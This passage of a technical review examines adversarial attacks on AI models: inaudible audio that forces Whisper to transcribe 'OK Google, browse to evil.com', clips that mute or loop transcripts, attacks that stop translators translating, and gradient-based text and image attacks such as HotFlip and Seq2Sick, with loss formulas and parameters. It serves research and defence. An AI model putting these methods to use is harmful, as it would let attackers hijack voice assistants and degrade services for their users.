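which drops to zero once the target character leads. (Their printed formula has the two terms the wrong way round.) They also gave each character its own weight, so that one difficult character no longer forced loud noise everywhere. The average peak fell from −31 dB to −38 dB, less than half the amplitude, but these examples reliably worked only with greedy decoding. With beam search, the output was often close to the target without matching it.

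Writing token by token is no protection in itself, since Qin and colleagues forced full sentences on the autoregressive recogniser Lingvo with 100% success.

### Why Whisper's first token needed extra weight

When Olivier and Raj tried the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack on Whisper, it often failed, and they traced the difficulty to the first token of the target. They doubled that token's weight, so for a target of $N$ tokens the loss became

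$$\frac{1}{N+1}\left[2\ell_1 + \sum_{n=2}^{N} \ell_n\right],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy of the $n$-th target token.

They don't explain why the first token is so hard to force, but teacher forcing is a plausible reason. The attack computes each later token's probability with the earlier target tokens as context. After "OK", the word "Google" is fairly likely whatever the recording contains. The first token has no earlier target tokens before it, so the altered sound alone has to make it more likely than the word the speaker really said.

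An average over tokens can also hide this failure. Suppose a target has ten tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.99. The true first word has a probability of 0.7. The average loss is only 0.17, but greedy decoding starts with the true word, so the other nine probabilities, which were conditioned on the target's first token, no longer apply. Doubling the first token's weight raises its share of the total weight from 10% to 18%.

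A targeted attack has to produce the chosen token at every position, while an untargeted attack needs only one wrong token. If an attacker had an independent 95% chance of placing each of ten target tokens, the whole sentence would appear only about 60% of the time. An attacker with just a 20% chance of changing each of ten reference tokens would cause at least one error about 89% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but long targets are still harder because every token has to be right.

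On Whisper medium, the targeted attack ran for up to 2,000 steps and took about 25 minutes per utterance, compared with 200 steps and two minutes for the untargeted attack. The time per step is similar, so the targeted attack takes longer almost entirely because it runs more steps. However, the 25 minutes covers more than forcing the sentence once. The targeted attack starts with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1, or about 15 dB, and cuts the limit by 30% after each success, up to eight times, so many of its steps may go into making a working perturbation quieter.

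### The results on Whisper

Olivier and Raj used a single target, "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and counted only exact transcriptions as successes. The table gives the success rate and the average SNR.

| Size | English-only, success | English-only, SNR | Multilingual, success | Multilingual, SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 94.1% | 41.3 dB | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| base | 100% | 38.7 dB | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
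| small | 82.4% | 40.0 dB | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 76.5% | 40.5 dB | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | | | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

Olivier and Raj attacked only 17 utterances, so each one changes the success rate by about 6 percentage points, and the 52.9% for multilingual small means nine successes. The difference between the English-only and multilingual models is more convincing than any single figure. At all four sizes that exist in both versions, the attack succeeded less often on the multilingual model and needed louder noise. Across these sizes, it succeeded 60 of 68 times on the English-only models and 47 of 68 times on the multilingual ones. Olivier and Raj suggest that multilingual training may help, but the multilingual models also had 243,000 more hours of training audio, and all the results depend on one English target.

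The last two averages, 29.5 and 26.6 dB, conflict with the stated rules. Olivier and Raj say that they count an attack as successful only if its SNR is above 30 dB, and that the SNR column averages only successful examples, so every average should be above 30 dB. The medium model's average might include failed attempts. That explanation doesn't work well for the large model. If its 14 successes were above 30 dB, its three failures would have to average below 11 dB to bring the overall average down to 26.6 dB, but the attack's loosest limit corresponds to about 15 dB. Olivier and Raj probably didn't apply the threshold to the large model. If so, its 82.4% success rate reflects louder noise and doesn't show that it is easier to control than the small model.

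### Controlling what image models write

In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues claim to be the first to control each token of a model's output with an imperceptible image perturbation. Their Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA) maximises the probability of a target text. They first tried PGD on LLaVA and couldn't force the outputs they wanted, so they changed the search in two ways.

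Instead of clipping pixels to the budget, VMA writes each pixel as

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x_{\text{low}} + \sigma(z)\,(x_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{low}}),$$

where $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest permitted values. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can adjust $z$ freely without ever leaving the budget. The second change is to use momentum, with the Adam optimiser. On the model Phi3, the success rate was 71% with neither change, 79% with the sigmoid alone, 88% with momentum alone and 96% with both. The average number of steps fell from 104 to 26.

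Wang and colleagues tested combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten targets on four models, and report an average success rate of 90.25%. The rates in their table average 90.75%, and the entries for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical for four of the five prompts, which may be a copying error. More seriously, they asked GPT-4o whether the target had manipulated the response, which is a looser test than an exact match and doesn't establish control of each token. Their claim to be first also looks wrong, since Schlarmann and colleagues had already made LLaVA output six exact strings in 2024. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer targets are harder to force.

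The untargeted attacker's advantage depends on how many wrong outputs are within reach. If a question can only be answered yes or no, the two kinds of attack are the same, because causing any error means producing the one wrong answer. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked whether an object was in a picture when it was, and used VMA to make the model say no. At a limit of 4/255, they got the wrong answer on at least 98.97% of 518 images in all four models.

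### When a targeted attack misses

A targeted attack that fails to produce the chosen sentence often still ruins the output. This happened when Żelasko and colleagues used random phrases as targets. On DeepSpeech 2, seven steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01 brought the word error rate against the true transcript to 97.5%.

A defence can also block the target phrase but leave the transcript badly wrong. Żelasko and colleagues' strongest targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 achieved an error rate of 5.1% against the target phrase. They then added a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from its spectrogram before recognition. The error rate against the target rose to 101.8%, so the attack no longer produced the chosen phrase. But the error rate against the true words was still 48.0%, compared with 14.1% for clean speech through the same vocoder.

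The gap is also wide when an attacker prepares images on other models. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) compares several targeted methods and reports how often each fooled the model and how often it reached the target. On UniDiffuser, a model that handles images and text, M-Attack fooled the model on 73.3% of images and reached the target on 23.1%. The rates for OPS were 94.4% and 52.3%.

Zini and colleagues found an even larger difference on Phi-3.5-Vision. Their untargeted encoder attack changed the main content of 93% of descriptions, but their attempts to make the model describe one random picture as another succeeded only about 2% of the time at every limit. They call the model highly robust to targeted attacks. VMA's results cast doubt on that, because its attack through the output probabilities made the closely related Phi3 produce most of the target outputs. The models and tests differ, but the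 2% may reflect the difficulty of steering through the encoder more than the limits of what an attacker can make the model write.

### Aiming at a wrong answer to cause any error

The containment argument is about which perturbations exist, but a search can fail to find them. An attacker who only wants an error may therefore do better by targeting a specific wrong answer. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) studied this for image classification in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*.

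The paper's simplest example has three classes and an input that can move only left or right. The correct class is 0. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to overtake class 0 within the budget. Moving left lets class 2 overtake class 0. The usual margin loss targets whichever wrong class scores highest, so a search that starts on the right moves toward class 1 and gets stuck. With two random starting points, an attack using this loss succeeds 75% of the time, while one that targets each wrong class in turn always succeeds.

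Gowal and colleagues call this the MultiTargeted attack. For each wrong class $j$, it maximises the difference $z_j - z_y$ between that class's score and the correct class's score. They prove that one run per wrong class finds the best attack if the budget is a convex set and the scores are linear functions of the input throughout it. Real networks are only approximately linear, and the measured gains are small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, MultiTargeted reduced one defended model's accuracy to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD with the same number of gradient computations. On a handwritten-digit model that behaves less linearly, PGD was slightly better, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

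Small gains in attack success can still change a conclusion about which model is more robust. On ImageNet, one of two defended models looked more robust than the other under PGD, but the two were about equal under the MultiTargeted attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues use the same idea on language models. Their untargeted test on questions about images first lowers the likelihood of several correct answers, one after another. For questions the model still answers correctly, it also tries to force fixed wrong answers, "Maybe" and "Word". The full procedure lowered standard LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQA v2 from 74.5% to 2.9% at a limit of 2/255. Fox and colleagues' attack left the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B at 80.4% at the same limit. The model sizes and scoring differ, but a gap this large supports the suspicion that Fox and colleagues' search was weak. The main results don't show how much of the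 drop came from the two fixed answers and how much from the longer search.

Wang and colleagues also used a targeted attack for an untargeted purpose. To stop models from describing paintings by Van Gogh, they used random token sequences as the target. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack made 78.3% to 90.4% of the descriptions irrelevant, depending on the model.

Olivier and Raj's results suggest that aiming at a chosen sentence could also raise Whisper's error rate more than plain ascent does. A transcript that reads "OK Google, browse to evil.com" has a word error rate close to 100% against almost any audiobook sentence. On the English-only medium model, the targeted attack produced that transcript for 13 of 17 utterances, which implies an average error rate of more than 70% even if the other four transcripts were perfect. The untargeted attack reached only 52.9% with louder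 perturbations, at 35 dB compared with an average of 40.5 dB for the targeted attack. The small English-only model shows the same pattern. For multilingual tiny, base and small, the targeted success rates are too low to tell which attack raises the error rate more.

This comparison isn't a fair one, since the targeted attack could take ten times as many steps and used a different optimiser. But the targeted attack may still have some advantage because of how its objective weights tokens. Lowering the reference likelihood puts the most weight on reference tokens that are already unlikely, whereas raising the likelihood of a target gives each target token a weight of $1 - p_t$, which shrinks as that token becomes more likely. The targeted attack therefore concentrates on the positions where the target token is still unlikely. Cisse and colleagues' success with the decoy "Forty Two" fits this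 explanation.

An unsuitable target can cancel the advantage. Seven steps towards random phrases ruined DeepSpeech 2's transcripts, but the same attack gave an error rate of only 22.6% on Żelasko and colleagues' autoregressive recogniser. With ten positions and 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sentences, too many to try them all in search of a better target. An attacker who wants just one error has far fewer options to try, because under greedy decoding it is enough for one wrong token to score higher than the reference token at one position. There are about 500,000 pairs of position and wrong token, or 50 if the attacker tries only the five highest-scoring wrong tokens at each position. A sequence version of the MultiTargeted attack could try those 50 in turn. This would find single errors, but an attacker who wants to spoil a whole transcript would still have to choose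 wrong tokens for many positions at once.

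## Can an attack silence the output or make it run on?

An attacker can spoil a whole transcript by changing a single decision that affects everything the decoder writes afterwards, such as when to stop, which language to write in, or whether to transcribe or translate. This can delete the text, repeat it many times or leave it untranslated, even if the model would otherwise have recognised every word.

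The reference likelihood includes the decision to stop, because the last reference token is the end-of-sequence token. If that token becomes the most likely one at the first step, the transcript is empty. If it becomes very unlikely at the last step, every reference word can still appear, but the model keeps generating tokens. Both changes lower the reference likelihood.

### Muting Whisper

Raina and colleagues silence Whisper with a short clip $a$ placed before the speech. They adjust the clip to maximise

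$$\prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_1 = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x^{(j)}), \qquad \lVert a \rVert_\infty \le 0.02,$$

where $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(J)}$ are training recordings from LibriSpeech and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of audio. The clip lasts 0.64 seconds, so the attacker has 10,240 audio samples to adjust, and the speech itself stays unchanged.

Silencing the output is a targeted attack by the usual definition, with the empty transcript as its target. But this target is much easier to force than a sentence because it is a single token.

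An adversarial audio clip can make Whisper return an empty transcript. One clip was optimised for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, and tested on 2,939 recordings not used in the optimisation. The share of empty transcripts ranged from 97.8% for the multilingual medium model to 99.7% for the English-only tiny model. The average transcript shrank from about 18 words to 0.56 or fewer. A random clip of the same length had no effect.

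The few recordings that the attack failed to silence were mostly long. On the medium model, their transcripts averaged 43.2 words without the attack, compared with 17.2 for the other recordings. The attack still shortened these transcripts to an average of 25.0 words, mostly through deletions. More speech may give the decoder more evidence that there is something to transcribe. Raina and colleagues' gradient measurements fit this explanation. On the medium model, the probability of the first token was about 24 times as sensitive to the clip as to the speech when the attack worked, but less than half as sensitive to the clip as to the speech when it failed.

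The clip also works less well when Whisper translates foreign speech into English. Raina and colleagues tested clips made for English transcription on translation from four languages. The tiny model still gave an empty output at least 94% of the time, but the medium model did so for only 10.5% of French recordings, 15.5% of Korean, 21.7% of Russian and 50.7% of German. The test changed the spoken language as well as the task, so either could explain the drop. Raina and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers less well to languages further from English, but the low figure for French doesn't fit that pattern.

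They call the clip imperceptible because it is short and has less power than speech. They also say it probably sounds like static, so a listener may well hear it without finding it suspicious. The clip's limit of 0.02 is ten times the 0.002 in Gao and colleagues' attacks. Lowering the limit or shortening the clip reduced the success rate, especially on the larger and multilingual models.

### A partly suppressed transcript

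Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, looked for quieter clips. On the English-only tiny and small models, they could lower the amplitude limit from 0.02 to about 0.005 and the length to about 0.4 seconds and still get mostly empty transcripts. They then relaxed the goal, so that the model could write a few tokens before stopping. The new objective is the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t = \text{end} \mid a \oplus x, \, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

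where $T$ is the number of early positions that count. With this objective, they suggest that an amplitude limit of about 0.00125 and a length of about 0.3 seconds may be enough to disrupt the transcript.

The formula doesn't quite match the goal, however. To cut a transcript short, the end-of-sequence token has to win at only one early position, but the average rewards a high probability at all of them. Suppose the probability is 0.001 at the first two positions and 0.99 at the third. The transcript stops after two tokens, which is what the attacker wants, yet the two low values still dominate the average, and the optimiser keeps working on them. A closer match would be the probability of stopping at any of the $T$ positions,

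$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - P_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at position $t$.

This mismatch may explain why, on the tiny model at a limit of 0.005, the supposedly weaker partial objective produced empty transcripts 97.9% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the original. On the small model the order was reversed. The partial objective produced empty transcripts 22.5% of the time and the original 94.8%, but Wong and Shen say that their partial attack on that model had not converged.

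The evidence for partial suppression is therefore still weak. Most of the results come from single runs on two small models. One table also lists 99.5% empty transcripts with an average length of 123, the same as without an attack, so some of its entries must be misplaced. The percentages above come from a separate table whose rates and lengths are consistent.

### The wrong language

Olivier and Raj's attack on Whisper's language detection raised the word error rate above 100% in some languages. As a control, they applied the same attack to English recordings with English as the target language, and it had no effect. The damage in the other cases therefore seems to come from the wrong language token rather than the noise itself.

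A universal version of the attack uses a single 30-second perturbation meant to make Whisper detect Serbian in any recording. It was optimised on only 70 sentences, ten from each of seven languages, at an SNR of about 40 dB, and it raised the word error rate by 20 to 40 points in all seven. The per-input attack raised the error rate more in the languages with little training data, but an attacker can add the universal perturbation to any recording without further computation.

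The decoder's output depends on both the language token and the sound, and the sound still provides evidence of the true language when the token is wrong. That would explain why some of the transcripts mixed the two languages.

### A translator that doesn't translate

The opposite problem occurs in speech translation, where the language token is correct but the model's output doesn't match it. In *When Translators Refuse to Translate*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked two models from the Seamless family, which translate speech directly into text or speech in another language. The attack makes the models transcribe the speech in its original language. An English audience listening to a French speaker would get an accurate French transcript instead of an English translation.

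They first tried an ordinary untargeted attack on the first token of the translation. It changed the wording but often kept the meaning, for example turning "Does your arm hurt you?" into "Is your arm hurting?". The sentence embeddings of the translations before and after the attack had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means they point in the same direction. But the attack stopped as soon as the first token changed, so this result is weak evidence of how much damage an attack on the likelihood of the whole reference translation could do.

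The original language is an attractive target because the model already considers its tokens much more likely than an average token. In English-to-French translation, the first token of the correct translation had an average logit of 15.1, the matching English token had 7.4, and the average token in the vocabulary had 1.1. The English token is therefore about 2,200 times less likely than the French one, while an average token is more than a million times less likely.

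The attacker first gives the model the same recording with the language token set to the original language, so that it acts as a speech recogniser, and records the probabilities it assigns to every token. The attacker then changes the sound until the model gives similar probabilities at the first five positions when translating. Wu and colleagues found these full distributions easier to match than a single required token at each position, since they leave some probability for plausible alternatives.

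The second part reduces the decoder's attention to the language token. Wu and colleagues added it because the model sometimes started in the original language and then went back to translating. For example, a recording that began "Tom and Jerry" could produce those three words followed by French, because names often stay the same in translation and don't commit the decoder to a language.

With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of recordings for one model and 95.8% for the other, averaged across six datasets. Partly translated outputs counted as failures. When the attack aimed at only the first token, the average success rate was still 88.5%. An output that begins in the original language usually continues in it, because training texts rarely change language after the first word.

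Together, the two parts raised the success rate only from 90.8% to 93.5%. Most of the effect seems to come from choosing a target to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

A universal version puts one second of sound at the end of the speech instead of the beginning. It succeeded on 71% to 79% of recordings similar to those used to make it. Sound at the end can change the first word of the output because the encoder processes the whole recording before the decoder generates any text.

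### How MORE makes a transcript run on

An attack can increase the computation needed for transcription by lengthening the output instead of muting it, because each extra token needs another pass through the decoder. SlothSpeech, a 2023 attack by Haque, Shah and colleagues, lowers the score of the end-of-sequence token so that the decoder doesn't stop. In Gao and colleagues' tests on LibriSpeech at 35 dB, SlothSpeech lengthened the average transcript from about 22 tokens to between 80 and 156, depending on the size of the Whisper model.

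SlothSpeech keeps the model writing but doesn't control what it writes. Under this attack, one transcript of the sentence about Roman type gives the first six words twice and then repeats "We're still in a learning career". MORE, an attack by Gao and colleagues, aims to make transcripts both longer and less accurate, and it pursues the two aims one after the other.

MORE first lowers the reference likelihood with 50 ordinary PGD steps. The second stage then starts from the perturbation that these steps produced, with two new losses. One compares the end-of-sequence token with its strongest rival $z$ at the last position $L$ of the output:

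$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} = P_L(\text{end}) - P_L(z)$$

Minimising this difference makes the model less likely to stop and gives it a particular token to continue with.

The other loss trains the perturbation towards repeated text. The attacker transcribes the altered recording with Whisper, removes the end-of-sequence token and writes the remaining tokens twice. The attacker then uses this doubled text as the target and lowers its cross-entropy for a fixed number of steps, before repeating the process with a new transcript. If Whisper outputs each target in full, a transcript of 20 tokens grows to 40, 80, 160 and 320 in four rounds. Gao and colleagues raise the length gradually because a very long target is hard to optimise from the start.

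The method also exploits a known weakness of Transformers. Once a sentence is in the context, the model becomes more likely to write it again, and each repetition increases that likelihood. The perturbation may therefore only need to start the loop, because the decoder's own output then helps keep it going.

The second stage's first target is the wrong transcript from the first stage, written twice. Minimizing cross-entropy on this target lengthens the output while preserving the errors, even though the second stage has no loss that lowers the likelihood of the reference transcript.

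On LibriSpeech at 35 dB, MORE gave Whisper large a word error rate of 53.72% and an average output of 301 tokens, compared with 21.84 tokens on clean speech. This requires about 14 times as many decoding steps, though the encoder's computation doesn't increase with the number of output tokens. In one example of MORE's effect, the transcript repeats "and her voice" about a hundred times. Plain PGD left the average length almost unchanged, at 21.80 tokens.

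Larger models resist ordinary errors better than smaller ones do, but apparently not run-on output. From the tiny model to the large one, the word error rate fell from 91% to 54%, while MORE's average output lengths were 296, 300, 214, 234 and 301 tokens, with no downward trend.

### Wrong output and long output are separable

Gao and colleagues also ran MORE with some of its losses removed. The table shows the results on LJ-Speech at 35 dB. They don't name the model, but the figures match those for Whisper tiny. They cut each transcript to the length of the reference, so the word error rate measures only the opening of the transcript.

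| Losses in the attack | WER of the opening | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean speech) | 5.34% | 18.55 |
| Reference likelihood | 93.63% | 30.60 |
| End of sequence | 47.10% | 116.05 |
| Repetition | 6.97% | 270.21 |
| End of sequence and repetition | 27.58% | 293.03 |
| Reference likelihood and end of sequence | 92.42% | 120.67 |
| Reference likelihood and repetition | 93.92% | 233.84 |
| All three | 90.85% | 296.66 |

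An attack can cause wrong words or excess length with little of the other. Lowering only the likelihood of the reference transcript makes nearly every word wrong but adds only about 12 tokens. Using only the repetition loss makes the transcript almost 15 times its normal length, but its opening is nearly as accurate as on clean speech.

Without the first stage, Whisper's initial transcript is nearly correct, and the attacker trains the perturbation towards the correct transcript written twice, so the opening of the output stays accurate. The ordinary word error rate would count every extra copy as insertions. It would probably be well over 1,000%, because about 250 extra tokens follow a reference of fewer than 20. Cutting the output to the reference length hides these insertions, but it also shows that the model still recognises the speech.

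The end-of-sequence loss damages the opening of the transcript more than the repetition loss does. It gives an error rate of 47.10% on its own, and adding it to the repetition loss raises the rate from 6.97% to 27.58% while lengthening the output by only 23 tokens. The loss targets the end of the transcript and does nothing to preserve the earlier words, so changing the audio to prevent stopping can change those words too. The row for this loss alone is identical to Gao and colleagues' results for SlothSpeech on Whisper tiny, so they evidently treat the two as the same attack.

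The choice of losses depends on the attacker's purpose. Repetition alone doesn't help an attacker get a banned phrase past a filter, because the phrase then appears in the transcript many times. An attacker who only wants to waste computing time can leave out the first stage.

### Spoken replies padded with silence

Language models that answer in speech have the same weakness. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked LFM2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio using PGD with an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.0001. This is one twentieth of MORE's limit of 0.002, or about three of the smallest steps in a 16-bit recording. As in SAGO, a voice activity detector restricts the perturbation to speech.

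Their main loss lowers the logit of the end-of-sequence token, with a weight that grows exponentially towards the end of the reply, where the model is most likely to stop. Three other losses raise the scores of the three most likely tokens at each step, keep the encoder's vectors close to those for the clean recording, and increase the expected length

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{t=1}^{N} t \, p_t \prod_{i=1}^{t-1}(1-p_i),$$

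where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping at step $t$ and the product is the probability of not having stopped earlier. Unlike the actual length, this average has a usable gradient.

Cheng and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens and counted an attack as successful if the reply reached that limit. The success rates were 87% on LFM2.5-Audio, 84% on Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% on Qwen2-Audio. Replies averaged roughly 190 to 210 tokens on clean recordings and more than 900 on attacked ones. Random noise had almost no effect.

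The text of the replies stayed largely the same. The extra tokens produced mostly silence between short fragments of speech. A language model compared the clean and attacked replies and scored their agreement at 4.75 out of 5 on average. When Cheng and colleagues removed the loss that keeps the encoder's vectors close to the clean ones, the score fell to 3.92, but the success rate barely changed. The repetition in MORE can also prolong the output without making its content wrong.

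The attack succeeds mostly by lowering the end-of-sequence logit. Without the loss that does this, the success rate fell from 84% to 12%. A simple version that uses only this logit succeeded 77% to 80% of the time, so the other losses add 3 to 8 points. Each result is based on 100 recordings, so some of that gain could be chance.

One part of their weighting is also hard to justify. They ignore every step where the end-of-sequence logit is zero or negative, arguing that the model will almost never stop there. But the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If the end-of-sequence token has a logit of −1 and every other token has −10 or less, stopping may still be the most likely outcome. Their expected length has the same problem, because they compute $p_t$ from this logit alone.

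### Loops in image models

*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies how such loops arise inside a model, mainly in language models that accept images. An existing attack called RECITE alters an image so that the model repeats itself. It caused loops in 88% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers, 92% of InstructBLIP's and all of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's, which each ran to 4,096 tokens.

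Each layer of a Transformer adds to a running set of numbers called the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues compared what each layer added at one point in a loop with what it added at the same point when the loop repeated, using normal answers as a baseline. The pattern their score associates with looping was strongest in the first four layers. In normal answers, the same score pointed to layers in the middle of the network. Answers that repeated words at the user's request looked like normal answers, so the early-layer pattern isn't simply a response to repeated words.

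They then tested whether these early differences help cause the loops, using pairs of text prompts with and without an attack. In the first layer of attacked runs, they replaced the values their method had identified with those from the matching normal run. This stopped the loop in 80% of cases, compared with 40% when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen values. All the reported rates are multiples of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five prompts.

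In the reverse test, adding the attack's differences to a normal run ended the answer after an average of two tokens but never started a loop. The early differences therefore seem to help sustain a loop without being enough to cause one. Zhang and colleagues didn't test speech models, and it isn't known whether the loops that MORE causes in Whisper begin the same way.

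## How do attacks on text tokens differ from attacks on sound and images?

An attacker can also lower the reference likelihood by changing written words. The loss is the same, with text in place of the recording or picture, but projected gradient descent can't search for the change directly. An audio sample can move from 0.1000 to 0.1001, while the word "cat" can only be kept or replaced with another word.

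The perturbation budget also differs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) contrasts the $L_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any element, with the $L_0$ norm, which counts how many elements change. Text attacks usually limit the $L_0$ norm because every changed word is visible, even if its replacement is similar.

### More options in sound, but no small steps in text

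Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens and the vocabulary has 50,000. Each token has 49,999 possible replacements, so there are about a million ways to change one token. An attacker who can test 1,000 texts per second needs about 17 minutes to try them all. There are about 475 billion ways to change two tokens, which would take about 15 years to test.

Text is harder to attack than sound, even though sound has an enormous search space. Ten seconds of audio at 16,000 samples per second contain 160,000 values. With a perturbation limit of 0.002, each sample of a 16-bit recording can take about 131 values, so the number of possible altered recordings has more than 300,000 digits. But the gradient gives a useful direction for every sample, and the attacker can change all the samples at once, so their tiny effects add up. A text attacker who may change only two words has to get the whole effect from two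 large changes.

### HotFlip ranks every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to estimate the effect of a jump. A language model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. If $e_a$ is the embedding of the current token and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, then replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by approximately

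$$\mathcal{L}(b) - \mathcal{L}(a) \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top g.$$

One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients at all 20 token positions. Multiplying these gradients by the embedding table scores all one million possible token swaps, and the attacker picks the swap with the highest score.

HotFlip's approximation assumes that the loss is nearly linear between the current token and its replacement. PGD relies on the same assumption, but only over a tiny step, after which it computes a new gradient. HotFlip has to move the whole distance between two tokens at once. For a given direction, its estimate also grows with the distance between the embeddings, so HotFlip favours distant tokens, for which the gradient at the current token is least reliable.

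An attacker therefore treats the scores as a shortlist and runs the model on each candidate. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, tested how much this checking matters by trying to change 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia text given to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The average loss per token was 3.92 on clean text and 8.52 with random replacements. Using only the replacement that the gradient ranked first gave a loss of 8.91, only slightly more than random, while running the model on the top 100 at each position and keeping the best gave 11.65.

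The comparison is rough because the attack keeps the original token if no candidate raises the loss, while the random control always changes it. The control also tries only one random token per position, so some of the advantage of a long shortlist may come from having more tries. A control that kept the best of 100 random tokens would show how much the gradient adds.

The best pair of swaps may not be the two best single swaps, because each swap changes the context for the other. Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradients after every swap and use beam search to keep several partly edited texts. With a beam of ten and three swaps, this takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Running the model on every possible swap at each stage would take about 30 million passes for the 20-token prompt.

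HotFlip's main experiment changed characters instead of words. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in an article about Soweto made a news classifier change its label from world news to science and technology. When the attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when the wrong label had to have a probability of at least 0.9. When the required probability was 0.5, the attack changed only 4.18% of characters on average.

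### Blends of tokens

Another approach makes the text temporarily continuous. At each position, the attacker replaces the token with a set of probabilities $\pi_i$ over the whole vocabulary and gives the model the weighted average of the embeddings,

$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j} \pi_{i,j} \, e_j.$$

If "good" has a weight of 0.6 and "fine" has 0.4, the model receives a vector between the embeddings of the two words. The attacker can change these weights in small steps that follow the gradient. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million weights, and the attacker can change all of them at once.

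*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores that determine each token's weight, then applies a softmax with an adjustable temperature. At a low temperature, most of the weight at each position falls on one token, so the blends resemble real text. The attack minimises a margin loss plus two penalties, one for unlikely wording and one for departing from the original meaning.

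The attack targeted classifiers built on GPT-2 and two other models. The GPT-2 classifier's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 6.6% on news articles and from 93.8% to 7.6% on film reviews. These classifiers give one label per text, so the results don't show how the method works on longer output. *Knowing When to Stop* had already combined Gumbel-softmax with PGD in 2019, and *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* applied it to translation in 2023.

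A blend of tokens can raise the loss even if no real token does. The vector halfway between "good" and "bad" may be unlike any the model was trained on, but the attacker has to submit one word or the other. Guo and colleagues therefore sample up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stop at the first one that fools the model. Sometimes the tokens also change when the text is written out and tokenised again. For example, an attack can choose "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokeniser then splits the word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack.

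Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, try to keep the blends close to real tokens throughout the search. After each gradient step, they project the weights so that none is negative and they sum to one. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A further projection limits

$$1 - \sum_j \pi_{i,j}^2,$$

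which is zero when one token has all the weight and 0.5 when two tokens share it equally. At every step they also convert the blend to real tokens, by taking the largest weight at each position, and measure the loss of that text. The attack returns the best real text it has found. Even so, Geisler and colleagues note that effective real prompts seem much harder to find than effective blends.

Converting all positions at once makes the problem worse, because the attacker chose each blend to work with the blends around it. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) introduces MANGO, an attack that converts one position, re-optimises the remaining blends to make up for the damage, and then converts the next.

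### Seq2Sick attacks whole sequences

In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) attacked models that summarise or translate text one word at a time. Their first method was to optimise the embeddings freely, then replace each one with its nearest real word. This failed on all 100 texts they tried when the goal was to force chosen keywords into a summary.

Seq2Sick instead moves each embedding to that of the nearest real word after every gradient step. This resembles PGD's projection, except that the permitted set is a collection of isolated points. If a step moves an embedding less than half the distance to the nearest other word, the projection restores the original word. The attack also penalises distance from real words. A second penalty, $\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert_2$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to word $i$'s embedding, keeps most words unchanged. Squaring the norms would favour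 spreading small changes over all the words.

Its untargeted version, the non-overlapping attack, tries to change every word of the output by applying the margin loss described earlier to the model's own clean output. The table gives results for three collections of news text and for English-to-German translation.

| Task | Average input length | Words changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gigaword | 30.1 words | 2.17 | 86.0% |
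| Summaries, DUC2003 | 35.5 words | 2.90 | 85.2% |
| Summaries, DUC2004 | 35.6 words | 2.50 | 84.2% |
| Translation | 11.5 words | 3.5 | 89.4% |

For translation, the attack changes nearly a third of the sentence, which is a large perturbation. The "non-overlapping" success criterion is also weaker than its name suggests, because it only compares words at the same position. One summary changed from "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" to "a vision for the world". Both contain "a", "the" and "world", but at different positions. Adding one word to the start of an otherwise perfect summary could shift every later word and count as a success.

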